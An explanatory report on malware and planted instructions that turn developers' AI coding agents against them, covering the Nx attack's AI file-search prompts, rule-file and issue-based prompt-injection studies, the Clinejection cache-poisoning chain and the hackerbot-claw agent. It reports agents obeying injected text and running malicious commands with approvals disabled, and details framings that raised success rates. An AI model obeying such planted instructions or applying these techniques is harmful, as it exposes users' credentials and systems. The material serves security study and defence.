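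The attacker had access to Nx's repositories for days without anyone noticing, and deleted records of automated jobs. On 18 May a malicious version of Nx Console appeared on Microsoft's extension marketplace and on Open VSX under the contributor's name. Nx had started to require a second person's approval for releases of its main packages but not of the extension, so one contributor's access was enough. A maintainer happened to read an automatic email about the unexpected release and withdrew it from Microsoft's marketplace 17 minutes after the upload. Open VSX sends no such emails, and the malicious version stayed there for 36 minutes.

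The number of victims is still uncertain. Microsoft reported 28 installations and Open VSX 41 downloads, but Nx's usage data showed about 6,000 activations of the malicious version. One user can activate an extension many times, and Microsoft's figure may leave out automatic updates. Hsu therefore advised everyone who had automatic updates on during that period to assume the attacker had compromised their machine.

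## How the Nx malware used victims' AI tools to look for secrets

The Nx malware could collect GitHub and npm tokens with a few lines of ordinary code because those tokens were in predictable places. Other secrets, such as cryptocurrency wallets, SSH keys and the settings of old projects, can be almost anywhere on a developer's disk, so the attacker used the victim's AI command-line tools to find them.

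### A search request in plain English

The malware checked whether the machine had Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI or the Amazon Q command-line tool. It ran whichever it found with an English prompt that asked the tool to list interesting files and save the list in a temporary folder. The code printed in Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025) shows that an ordinary function then read each listed file and added its contents to the data that the malware uploaded to GitHub.

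The AI tool therefore only had to record where files were, not steal them. In later versions of the prompt, the attacker told it not to move or change the files, or read more than necessary. These restrictions didn't hinder the attack, because the malware read the files itself, and they made the request look like harmless maintenance.

A coding agent normally asks the user before it runs a command. Nobody would have been there to answer during a package installation, so the malware started each tool with the option that turns these questions off. All three makers offer such an option for users who want to leave an agent working alone, so the attacker did not need a flaw in any of the tools. Anthropic's official description of its option is "Skip permission prompts (use with caution)", according to the security company Deepwatch, which collected the descriptions.

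The Nx malware ran under the victim's own account and gave the AI tool its request in the same way the victim would have, so the tool had no obvious way to tell the malware's requests from the victim's. This differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that an AI reads while working for someone else.

### What a prompt offers an attacker

A file search does not need AI, and the earliest prompt specified folders and file names in so much detail that it was almost a program. For *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty (2025) tried the prompt on a test Mac, and Gemini turned it into a standard search command. The command failed because it used options macOS does not support, so Gemini rewrote it and finished the search. A fixed script with the same mistake would have stopped there, though an attacker with a Mac could have found the mistake in advance.

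Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* suggests other reasons for using a prompt. Security software often recognises malware by patterns in its code. An English prompt may not match those patterns, and the commands a model writes in response vary from one run to the next. A laboratory that runs suspicious packages to see what they do would need a working AI tool to observe the search. Security software on the victim's machine may also already trust the AI tool. In an interview for Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025), McCarty described the method as an evolution of "living off the land", which means attacking a machine with programs already installed on it.

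Relying on a victim's AI tools makes the malware less reliable. The tool may be missing or signed out, the model may refuse, and the attacker cannot know beforehand what it will do on a stranger's computer. The tools also send their requests to an AI company, which can investigate its records and block the campaign. Wiz concluded that the attackers would have done better to generate the search code themselves, test it and include it in the malware. Its researcher guessed that they used AI mainly for the novelty.

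### Rewriting the prompt during the attack

The attacker changed the prompt's wording at least twice in about two hours. The releases that began at 6:32 p.m. US Eastern time on 26 August contained a prompt for finding cryptocurrency wallets, private keys and files of passwords. At 7:54 p.m. the attacker removed the mention of wallets and told the tool that it was an authorised penetration tester (someone a company permits to attack its own systems) and should list any text files of interest. By 8:37 p.m. the attacker had removed the penetration tester claim too, and told the tool that it was a file-search agent that should look for configuration files, which often contain passwords, and leave out source code.

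Wiz described these three versions and wrote that there were "at least" three. McCarty, who examined 11 of the 19 malicious releases, counted four. The fourth is a broader file search that does not exclude source code. He found it in release 21.7.0, where Wiz reported the penetration-test wording. Snyk printed the same broader text, so it did exist.

McCarty ran all four prompts on Claude Code and Gemini CLI, with permission prompts off and usually from an empty folder.

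| Prompt | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Wallets and keys | Refused every time | Worked every time, listing 37,810 files |
| Claimed penetration test | Worked every time, listing 181,071 files | Worked about half the time, once listing some 408,000 files |
| Broad file search | Worked in 2 of 10 runs, once listing 587 files | Never worked |
| File search without source code | Worked about half the time, listing 89 files | Created the list file in 2 of 5 runs |

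The file counts are a poor measure of success. A list of 181,071 text files must be mostly manuals, licences and logs, and the malware would have tried to put them all in a single upload. More importantly, no wording worked reliably on both tools, which a few trial runs would have revealed. McCarty inferred that the attacker had planned little and was in effect testing the prompts on real victims.

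### From 1,700 victims to fewer than 100 secrets

The best evidence of how well the search worked comes from the victims' data. Wiz obtained this data for over 1,000 of the more than 1,700 users whose secrets had reached GitHub, and treated those users as representative of the rest. The sample cannot include people whose machines ran the malware but uploaded nothing.

About half the victims had at least one of the three AI tools. Most of these had Claude Code, while roughly 15 percent had Gemini and 5 percent Amazon Q. The installed tools did not always work. Some accounts had run out of credit or lacked valid credentials, and some tools had faulty settings for MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting AI tools to outside programs. In some cases Claude Code required the user to approve the option meant to skip approvals.

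Even when a tool started, the model sometimes refused the request. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. Wiz linked refusals to the phrase "penetration testing", which the attacker had presumably added to make the request look legitimate.

That finding seems to conflict with McCarty's tests, in which Claude accepted the penetration-test prompt every time. Wiz's evidence should count for more because it comes from many victims' machines, while McCarty's comes from one Mac. He also published two weeks after the attack, and Anthropic could have changed the model or its safeguards by then. But the penetration-test wording is unlikely to explain all the refusals. Even by Wiz's list of versions, it was in the newest releases for only 43 minutes of the roughly four hours before npm removed them. Unless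 installations were concentrated in that period, Claude must have refused other wordings too, most likely the wallet prompt, which it always refused in McCarty's tests.

Almost a quarter of Gemini's runs failed for a different reason. By default, Gemini CLI restricts an agent to its workspace, the folder it treats as the current project, and the option that lets the agent act without asking evidently did not always lift that restriction. Many searches, with all three tools, covered only Nx's own folder, probably because npm runs an install script from inside the package's folder and the agent therefore treated Nx as the project to search. Each of these searches gave the attacker the same 14 or 15 harmless Nx files.

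The AI search leaked files in under a quarter of cases. Wiz counted over 20,000 files from 250 cases involving 225 users, some of whom had run the malware more than once. That averages about 80 files per case, but many cases yielded only the Nx files, so others must have yielded far more.

Together, those files held fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets, or less than one for every 200 files. Most were keys for AI services, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or for cloud platforms. The attacker first looked for wallets, but Wiz saw no sign that the search had captured anything related to cryptocurrency.

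Wiz put the total number of secrets leaked in the first phase at more than 2,000, so the AI search contributed under 5 percent and ordinary code collected the rest. This comparison is rough, because the count for the AI search comes from Wiz's sample and the total may describe the whole incident. Compared with the roughly 1,100 valid secrets that GitGuardian found in its own collection of repositories, the AI search's share would be about 9 percent.

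GitGuardian found an AI tool on 33 percent of infected systems, compared with half in Wiz's sample. The malware tried to use one on 366 systems and produced the list of files on 95 of them, or 26 percent. Wiz did not specify what its "under a quarter" is a fraction of, but 225 users in a sample of just over 1,000 suggests that it means all victims. In that case, up to 45 percent of victims with an AI tool lost files through it, a much higher rate than GitGuardian's. Neither company described its counting closely enough to explain the gap. By both counts, the search failed more often than it worked, and the successes Wiz counted seem to include the worthless lists of Nx files.

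### Refusals as an accidental barrier

GitGuardian attributed much of the failure to the models and called their refusals an "unintentional but valuable security control". "Unintentional" seems right, because AI companies train models to refuse mainly to stop users from misusing them. Here the refusals protected users from another program on their own machines.

Calling the AI tools' refusals "valuable" needs more qualification. According to Wiz, refusals were one of several obstacles to the AI search, along with faulty installations and searches confined to the wrong folder. A refusal stopped the AI search but not the theft of GitHub and npm tokens. In McCarty's tests, Claude went from always refusing to always complying when the attacker stopped mentioning wallets and claimed to have permission.

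The AI search mattered little in the breach of the company that lost its production systems to the intruder UNC6426. Google Cloud, which calls the Nx malware QUIETVAULT, found that the malware had attempted a search with the AI tool on the employee's machine, using the last version of the prompt. But the intruder got in with the employee's GitHub token. In the summary of its report, Google Cloud credits language models with automating the credential theft and the move from a developer's machine to full control of the cloud. The report's detailed account of the breach does not support this, since the intruder relied on that token and conventional tools.

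### Whether the Nx malware was the first

Snyk called the Nx attack "likely one of the first" documented cases of malware using AI command-line tools to search for and steal data. Snyk was right to hedge, because the prompt in Amazon Q's extension came about six weeks earlier. That attempt failed, and Wiz's comparison of the two cases shows that its command for starting the AI tool was wrong. The Amazon Q attacker was therefore the first known to try using victims' AI tools, though to delete files, and the Nx attacker was the first known to get results.

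Malware had used AI models before the Nx attack, but not through victims' own AI tools. On 17 July 2025, the day Amazon released the compromised extension, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malware called LameHug. LameHug used a model on Hugging Face, a platform for openly available AI models, to write commands for gathering documents and system information, and then ran them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) attributes LameHug to APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, and describes it as the first malware Google had seen querying a language model in live operations. The report also lists QUIETVAULT, another name for the Nx malware, as AI-using malware found in operations.

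LameHug's operators needed keys for the AI service, probably stolen ones, which the service could cancel. The Nx attacker didn't need keys because the malware made its request through each victim's own account. But the search therefore depended on which AI tools the victim had installed and how well they were working.

### Later attempts

At least three pieces of malware used victims' AI tools in the first months of 2026. Based on the published evidence, none did better than the Nx malware.

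Raj (2026), in *SANDWORM_MODE*, examined a set of npm packages from February with names that imitated popular ones. The packages installed a malicious MCP server, a program that offers functions to an AI tool, and added it to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other assistants. The descriptions of its functions, which the model reads but the user does not see, contained instructions to collect SSH keys and cloud credentials, pass them to the server and not mention it. Unlike the Nx prompt, this was prompt injection, and it could work the next time the developer used the assistant. But the server only saved the data it received to the victim's own disk, and Raj found no code that sent it on. The malware again relied on ordinary code for npm and GitHub tokens, wallets and password managers.

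Around the end of the same month, an attacker published two tampered versions of the editor extension for Trivy, a widely used security scanner, on Open VSX. According to grith's *AI Agent Backdoors Trivy Security Scanner, Weaponizes a VS Code Extension*, the tampered versions started five AI tools with approvals turned off: Claude Code, Gemini, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot and Amazon's Kiro. The official vulnerability record, NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, confirms that version 1.8.12 contained code that used a local coding agent to collect and send out sensitive information.

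The prompt in that version was about 2,000 words long. The attacker cast the agent as a forensic investigator, cited financial and privacy laws, and told it to report the credentials it found through every available channel, including email and Slack. The prompt did not specify recipients, so messages sent from the victim's own accounts probably would not have reached the attacker. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) records that the attacker refined the method in version 1.8.13. The attacker now told the agent to write a report and upload it to a new repository in the victim's GitHub account, much as the Nx malware had done with ordinary code.

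grith, which sells a product for controlling coding agents and has no reason to play the attack down, reported no evidence that either version got any data out. The Nx attacker had asked the AI for a list and left the theft to code. The Trivy attacker asked the agents to do all of it, and grith describes no ordinary code that would have taken over if they refused.

In April, attackers compromised the command-line version of the password manager Bitwarden. Unlike the Nx malware, theirs first tested whether the victim's AI tools worked. GitGuardian found that it sent a short greeting to six tools at once and chose whichever answered first, so it would have skipped any that were signed out or out of credit. Once it found a working tool, it added a long anti-AI manifesto to the files that run when the victim opens a terminal. GitGuardian does not describe the malware using AI to search for secrets.

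An attack discovered in October 2026 used a planted instruction file, so it did not need malware to start the AI tool. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes the file, which was in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Coding agents automatically read such files in the folder where they start work and treat the contents as directions from the user. This one directed the agent to install a known malicious npm package (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). Forever stopped the agent before any code ran. The company warned that a website can place such a file on a visitor's computer, but it could not determine how this one had arrived.

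## How often planted instructions succeed against coding agents

Coding agents can follow planted instructions even when every part of the product works as designed, so an attacker does not always need a software flaw. Agents read rule files, which are text files in a project folder that describe how the developers want code written. Developers copy these files from each other and from public collections. Researchers have measured how often agents obey malicious instructions planted in these files or similar places. The rates range from almost zero to more than 90%, partly because the studies tested different things.

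### The AIShellJack experiment

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test in *Your AI, My Shell*, using a system they named AIShellJack. They paired each of five rule files from a popular public collection with an open-source project of the same kind. They then created 314 malicious instructions, covering 70 attack techniques, from a library of commands that security teams run on their own machines to check whether their defences detect an attack. The library follows MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques from real attacks. The researchers removed words such as "steal" and "adversary", and presented each task as a debugging step that the agent had to complete first.

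In each run, AIShellJack opened a project with a poisoned rule file, asked the agent to reorganise the code according to the rules, and recorded the commands the agent ran within three minutes. The researchers tested Cursor's automatic mode, which picks the model, on all five projects. On one TypeScript project, they also tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both in Cursor and in VS Code with GitHub Copilot. They ran each combination once, for a total of 2,826 runs.

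An attack counted as successful if the agent ran a command that matched the instruction's purpose, even if it did not finish the job. Software judged this by comparing the agent's commands with the expected one, and a match of one fifth could be enough. Two of the researchers checked 339 runs by hand and found that the software had judged 99.1 percent of them correctly. They also found that the agent had carried out the whole instruction in 89.6 percent of the successful attacks. The published success rates run from 41 to 84 percent. If that 89.6 percent held throughout, the rates for fully completed attacks would be about 37 to 75 percent.

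The results for the TypeScript project show how much the editor mattered.

| Editor and model | Ran the attack | Ran only ordinary commands | Ran no commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic mode | 83.4% | 4.5% | 12.1% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 11.5% | 13.1% |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% | 8.0% | 24.8% |
| Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% | 21.3% | 26.8% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 44.9% | 11.5% |

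Each of the two Claude rows adds up to more than 100 percent, so at least one figure in each must be slightly wrong. The paper's main text gives 76.8 percent for Cursor with Gemini, but only 73.9 percent fits the other outcomes for that combination.

Moving from Cursor to Copilot lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points with Claude and by 33 with Gemini. Changing the model within one editor changed the rate by 5 to 11 points, with Gemini easier to attack than Claude in Cursor but harder in Copilot. A model's resistance therefore seems to depend on the product around it, such as the editor's own instructions to the model and the way it presents a rule file. The researchers recorded commands but not the agents' reasoning, so the experiment cannot separate these causes or show how many failed attacks were refusals and how many were cases where the agent overlooked the instruction.

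Success rates also varied with the attacker's goal. In Cursor's automatic mode, averaged over the five projects, instructions to gather information about the machine succeeded 91 percent of the time. The rate was 68 percent for obtaining credentials, 63 percent for gaining lasting access and 56 percent for sending data out, though the last figure is based on only nine instructions. A plausible reason is that developers' tools routinely list files and read settings, while an upload to an unknown server looks out of place in a code cleanup.

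One instruction told the agent to read the list of SSH keys allowed to log in to the machine and write it back unchanged. This was harmless, but an attacker could use a similar instruction to add their own key, which the tampered Claude Code extension tried to do with ordinary code. Four of the five combinations of editor and model complied, while Copilot with Gemini only installed some packages for the project.

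The researchers also varied the wording for 20 of the instructions. The attacks succeeded 15 to 19 times out of 20 whatever the user asked for, even when the user did not mention the rule file. The attacker's framing mattered far more. With the debugging excuse alone, none of the 20 worked, so a test of only that wording would have suggested that Cursor was safe. When the text presented the task as compulsory, 17 worked. These numbers are small and each test ran only once, but they show that the success rate depends on the attacker's wording as much as on the agent.

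### What the test assumed about approval

These rates apply to agents that could run any command without asking. The researchers turned on automatic approval in both editors and left Copilot's list of forbidden commands empty, so that thousands of tests could run unattended. They argue that many developers work this way. A developer who reads and approves each command might notice the attack and stop it, but the experiment does not measure how often that would happen.

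To show that approval is not complete protection, Liu and colleagues changed the instructions to make the agent write the malicious command into the project's source code. The agent did so in 88.2 percent of 314 tests. The command could then run the next time the developer started the program, without a request for approval. This is good evidence that agents will write such code, but the harm would still depend on whether the developer read the changes before running the program.

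The experiment also began with the poisoned file already in the project, the editor signed in and the model working. Many of the Nx malware's AI searches failed because the victim's machine didn't meet one of the equivalent conditions. The figures of 41 to 84 percent therefore apply only once those conditions are met. Estimating how many developers a poisoned file would harm also requires knowing how many open it with an agent and how many let that agent act alone.

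### Other routes to the agent, and how many files are poisoned

Rule files are only one way to reach an agent. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) classifies attacks by how they are delivered, what form they take and how they spread. An attack can arrive directly through the agent's main input, indirectly through repositories, documentation or web pages, or through the protocols that connect the agent to its tools. It can be plain text, a meaning hidden in code, or an image or sound. It may act once, persist on the machine, or copy itself to other projects and agents.

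AIShellJack covers a small part of this scheme because all its instructions were plain text in a repository file. The malicious MCP server in the SANDWORM_MODE packages used the protocol route. The Nx prompt would count as a direct attack in this scheme, although it was not planted text.

In May 2026, the AIShellJack team (Liu, Zhao and colleagues) published *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*. They set out to measure how prevalent such attacks are, but their own measurements are the previous year's AIShellJack success rates, for the same versions of Cursor and Copilot. These rates measure how often an agent obeys a poisoned file, not what share of files are poisoned. The team also writes that the results did not depend on the project, but the original data only partly support this. In Cursor's automatic mode, the overall success rate ranged from 67 to 84 percent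 across the five projects, and instructions to gain higher privileges worked 87 percent of the time on three of them but 45 percent on another.

The article's figures for files in circulation come from the security company Snyk, which scanned 3,984 agent skills, or packages of instructions that teach an agent a particular task, from the largest public collections. Snyk found critical security problems in 13.4 percent of them, or roughly 530. The problems included credential theft and hidden backdoors, and 91 percent of the skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious combined prompt injection with conventional malware. The 13.4 percent figure is the nearest thing to a measure of prevalence, but it counts each published skill once, regardless of how many times it was installed. Publishing a skill took only a text file and a week-old GitHub account, so an attacker could easily fill a collection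 with malicious skills.

Liu and colleagues are pessimistic about the defences of the time. They note that attackers have got around approval prompts by acting before the prompt appears, or by persuading the agent to turn approval off in its own settings. They think filters that look for suspicious instructions have a deeper problem, because a language model receives the developer's request and the contents of a file as one stream of text, with nothing in its structure to mark which part has authority. They conclude that filtering will remain fragile until this design changes. Their argument explains why perfect filtering is hard, but does not establish how low better training could push the success rate.

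### Results for the models of 2026

Training has greatly reduced the success rate of planted instructions on some tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for its April 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, includes a benchmark run by the security testing company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute. Across 19 scenarios, a single attempt succeeded about 18 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 14 percent against Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.1 percent against Mythos Preview. The benchmark tests agents in general, so these figures do not apply directly to an agent that edits code and runs commands.

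Later models continued the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on all its prompt-injection tests. These comparisons with Anthropic's earlier models do not show how often attacks succeed.

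Anthropic also reported that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In tests as an agent in Claude Code and in computer use, without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. The Nx attacker made such a claim by posing as a penetration tester. A model can therefore get better at ignoring text hidden in a file while becoming more willing to help malware that prompts it directly.

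A different model from the one the developer selected may also answer, because Fable's safeguards hand some requests to a fallback model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reported that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on that model.

Outside tests have been less encouraging. *IssueTrojanBench (2026)* tested 696 variants of malicious instructions in issues, the bug reports and requests that people file on a project's page, and 79 percent succeeded. Instructions to loosen the agent's security rules in AGENTS.md, a common rule file, succeeded 84.7 percent of the time. Moving the text within the issue, changing its capitalization or translating it into French made no difference. "Spotlighting", which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request, did not prevent the attack in any configuration tested.

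The gap between 0.1 and 79 percent is too large for the choice of model alone to explain. When a developer asks an agent to fix an issue, the agent is supposed to do much of the work the issue describes. Malicious steps are therefore harder to tell from legitimate ones in an issue than in an email or a web page, where an instruction to the agent is suspicious in itself. Rule files pose the same difficulty because they are meant to contain instructions for the agent.

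Such attacks can still work against newer models. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes one that worked against Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex while they were searching for vulnerabilities, with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A demonstration like this shows that an attack can succeed but doesn't measure how often it does.

### A low rate over many attempts

If an attack has a 1 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. That chance passes 50 percent at 69 attempts and reaches 95 percent at about 300. An agent that answers every new issue on a public project could give an attacker that many attempts at almost no cost.

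Real attempts are often not independent. If one planted text in a hundred always works on a model and the others never do, the average success rate is 1 percent. Repeating a single text a hundred times is then no better than trying it once, but trying all hundred texts is certain to succeed. The benchmark results for Mythos Preview suggest some dependence of this kind. At a rate of 0.1 percent per attempt, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once 9.5 percent of the time, but the success rate after 100 attempts is "near-zero" according to the summary. AIShellJack ran each instruction only once, so its rate is the share of different instructions that worked and can't show how likely a particular one is to work on a second try.

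If an attacker plants a file in a popular project, 10,000 developers open the project with an agent, and each has a 1 percent chance of harm, the attack will compromise 100 of them on average. That average is the same whether or not the outcomes are independent. Dependence changes how much the number varies, since one model update could protect everyone or nobody. A 1 percent success rate can be enough for a supply-chain attack, which reaches many people through software they already trust.

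### The instruction file aimed at Codex

Forever Security had a rare chance to test an attacker's own text, an AGENTS.md file that it found in a customer's Downloads folder in October 2026. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reported that Codex ran the program named in the file in more than 90 percent of attempts. Most tests used a harmless program that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real malicious package once, on an isolated virtual machine.

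The file was about 13 kilobytes of ordinary-looking engineering guidelines, with the harmful part near the end. Codex refuses a short request to install such a package, so the file's length and dull tone helped the attack, much as the framing had in AIShellJack. Its instructions were to add a tool server to Codex's settings, and starting that server would install the package. Because these settings apply to the whole computer, every later Codex session would have started the server, even in an unrelated project.

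Forever's researchers then wrote a comparable file for Claude Code. It contained instructions to send the agent's traffic through a "company gateway" that was actually the researchers' own server, which would have exposed the user's login token. Claude complied about half the time. The two rates are not a fair comparison of the products, because the files differed in wording and goal, and an attacker wrote the other file. The researchers did, however, find Claude much harder to fool.

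Even at these rates, an attack harms a real user only if several other conditions hold. Codex obeys the file only in a folder it trusts, and it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. A website can put the file there, but David cites a test in which the Brave browser asked the user first, while Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved it and showed a notification. He also notes that the package belonged to a campaign that delivered malware to Windows, whereas the planted file used a program found only on Macs, so installing the package may have done little on a Mac.

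Forever Security says that about half its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Its summary for managers makes a much weaker claim, that half the companies it measured had employees using coding agents. The company sells protection against these attacks, and David could not check its usage figures. Forever Security also argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had nothing to patch, because the agents were following instruction files as intended. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* found no public reply from either by 2 November.

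Other files found in the wild bypass the model, so their success doesn't depend on how often models obey planted text. Google Cloud described a malicious settings file in a fake coding challenge, linked to a known attacker. When a developer opened the project, the file caused their editor to download and run code. Security scanners missed it for several days.

No one has counted how many planted instruction files agents have encountered outside the laboratory, so the known cases there give no success rate to compare with the measured ones. They are also a biased sample. Forever noticed its file because an alert went off when Codex tried to install a package already known to be malicious. A less recognisable instruction, such as the change of gateway in the Claude test, would not have set off that alert.

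## Attacks on AI agents that run inside automated builds

Popular open-source projects receive more issues and pull requests than their maintainers can read. Many therefore run a coding agent inside their automated build service, which starts it whenever someone opens an issue or proposes a change. The agent labels the issue, answers simple questions, reviews the code or drafts a fix. More than 10,000 public workflows use Anthropic's ready-made component for running Claude Code on GitHub, according to *When an AI agent came knocking*, an account from the software company Datadog by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper.

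An ordinary workflow runs the commands its maintainers wrote, so an outsider can subvert it only through a mistake, such as when Nx pasted pull request titles into a shell command. An AI agent chooses its commands after reading the outsider's text, so that text can affect the build even when the maintainers have kept it out of the shell. Nobody is there to refuse a suspicious command, and the build environment may hold tokens for the project, which can be worth more to an attacker than one developer's files.

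### PromptPwnd

In December 2025 the security company Aikido named this weakness PromptPwnd. As Daelman explained in *PromptPwnd*, an attack could work only if an outsider was able to start the workflow and get text to the agent. The agent also needed tools that could run commands or change the repository, and access to a token or key worth stealing.

Aikido's main example was Google's repository for Gemini CLI, where Gemini sorted incoming issues. Google's workflow put each issue's title and body into environment variables, the usual remedy for the flaw that exposed Nx. This stops the shell from treating the text as a command, but the model still reads it. Google had also limited the agent to four commands, which printed text or let it view, edit and comment on issues. These commands were still enough for Aikido to plant instructions that made the agent edit the issue and put the workflow's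 secret keys in its body, where anyone could have read them. Aikido ran the test on a private copy with dummy credentials, and Google fixed the flaw within four days of the report.

Aikido, which sells a scanner for such flaws, counted at least five Fortune 500 companies with affected workflows but did not name them. It had confirmed a working attack on only some of the workflows it found. Other AI companies had chosen safer defaults. The GitHub components for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run only for people with write access to the repository unless a maintainer turns that check off, and with Codex the maintainer would also have to disable a second safeguard. Daelman called opening Claude Code to everyone "extremely dangerous", because it almost always let Aikido's testers obtain a privileged GitHub token. Later that month, the maintainers of another coding assistant opened Claude Code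 to everyone.

### From an issue title to Cline's release build

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude Code read each new issue and wrote a first response. Any GitHub user could trigger the workflow by opening an issue. The workflow inserted the issue's title directly into the prompt for Claude Code, which could run shell commands.

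In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan described testing this on a copy of the repository. He wrote an issue title that looked like an error message and asked the agent to install a missing tool. Claude Opus 4.5 installed it in every attempt. The tool's install script ran Khan's code before Claude could examine it.

This access was of limited use because the agent's GitHub token allowed it to read the code and write to issues but not to change the code, and the only other secret within reach was a key for Anthropic's service. The danger came from a build cache that this workflow shared with the one that published Cline's nightly test versions.

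A build cache saves time by storing files that every build needs, such as the project's dependencies, under a name that later builds look up. On GitHub, any workflow running on a repository's main branch can write to that branch's cache, even if the maintainers never meant the workflow to use a cache. In cache poisoning, an attacker who can run code in a harmless-looking workflow stores tampered files under a name that a more privileged workflow will look up. The privileged workflow then fetches the files and runs them with access to its secrets, without any change to the project's source code.

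GitHub does not let a workflow overwrite an existing cache entry, and Cline's agent had no permission to delete one. But when a repository's cache exceeds its limit, 10 GB by default, GitHub removes the least recently used entries. It used to do this about once a day. On 20 November 2025 it began removing them immediately, so an attacker could now fill the cache with junk, force out the genuine entries and create new ones under the same names within a single run. Khan had already published a tool, Cacheract, to demonstrate cache poisoning, and in December he updated it to automate these steps.

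Cline's nightly workflow fetched its packages from the cache and had the tokens for publishing to Microsoft's extension marketplace, Open VSX and npm. The workflow for regular releases didn't use the cache, but this gave little protection because the nightly tokens could publish regular releases too. The two marketplaces tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and on npm the nightly and regular releases belonged to the same package.

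Cache poisoning does not require an AI agent. Nesbitt, who writes about package managers, traced two December 2024 releases of the Ultralytics Python library that contained a cryptocurrency miner to a poisoned cache. A year later, Khan used the technique against Angular, Google's web framework. He started from an ordinary injection flaw in a test workflow that had no secrets and a read-only token, and by the next day he had a more powerful token. He described the remaining steps to Angular's main code but did not carry them out, and wrote in *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* that Google paid him $31,337. Cline's agent gave attackers the same kind of starting point as that injection flaw, and they could exploit it just by opening an issue.

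### The unauthorised release

Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach someone, but got no useful reply. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes, as Rizwan (2026) recounts in the company's post-mortem, *Unauthorized Cline CLI npm publish on February 17, 2026*.

By then someone had probably poisoned the cache. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly builds had failed in a way typical of Cacheract. The day after Khan's article appeared, an anonymous sender told him they had working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline answered on 11 February that it had replaced all its publishing tokens.

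Cline had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. It had checked the deletion on npm's token page for organisations, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

The attacker left the Cline program unchanged from the previous release and added only a script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. Likhith (2026), of StepSecurity, reported that the company's monitoring system flagged the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline published a clean version at 19:23 UTC and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later, so the unauthorised version was current for about eight hours. Likhith reported roughly 4,000 downloads. Cline said its editor extensions,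 which have far more users, were never affected.

Rizwan called the payload benign, and the security company Endor Labs judged the impact low. OpenClaw is legitimate software that gives an AI agent access to a user's computer, but these users had not agreed to that access. The attacker could have used the same token to publish a credential stealer like the one in the Nx packages. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* notes that Cline had set up trusted publishing, which lets npm accept a release directly from an approved build without a stored token. The attacker bypassed it by using a long-lived token that still worked.

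Nobody has publicly proved that the token was stolen through the issue-sorting agent, as SafeDep noted in *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. Khan called the agent the most obvious way in but did not rule out others. Rizwan explained what an attacker could have done with the agent but did not identify an issue that was used to attack it. The failed builds are good evidence that someone tampered with the cache. Khan's research did not cause them, since he tested only on his own copy, according to a note from him reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. The failures also began nine days before his article, so the article probably did not prompt the tampering. Cline confirmed that the exposed token was used to publish the release.

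### hackerbot-claw

Less than two weeks after the Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw was attacking build workflows across several well-known projects. The account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5. Its profile listed 47 weakness patterns to search for and asked for cryptocurrency donations.

It is unknown how much a person directed the attacks. Sharma (2026) reported in *hackerbot-claw*, an analysis for StepSecurity, that the account attacked one repository six times over 18 hours, changing its method until the fifth and sixth attempts worked. That fits an agent learning from failed builds, but a person with an AI tool could have done the same.

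Sharma described attacks on seven repositories.

| Target | Way in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a popular list of Go software | Changed a script that the workflow ran | Ran code and stole a token that could change the repository |
| Akri, a cloud computing project | Changed a script that the workflow ran | Ran code |
| Trivy, a security scanner | Changed a build step | Stole a token and, with it, control of the repository |
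| Datadog's infrastructure scanner | Hid a command in a file name | Ran code and pushed a harmless commit |
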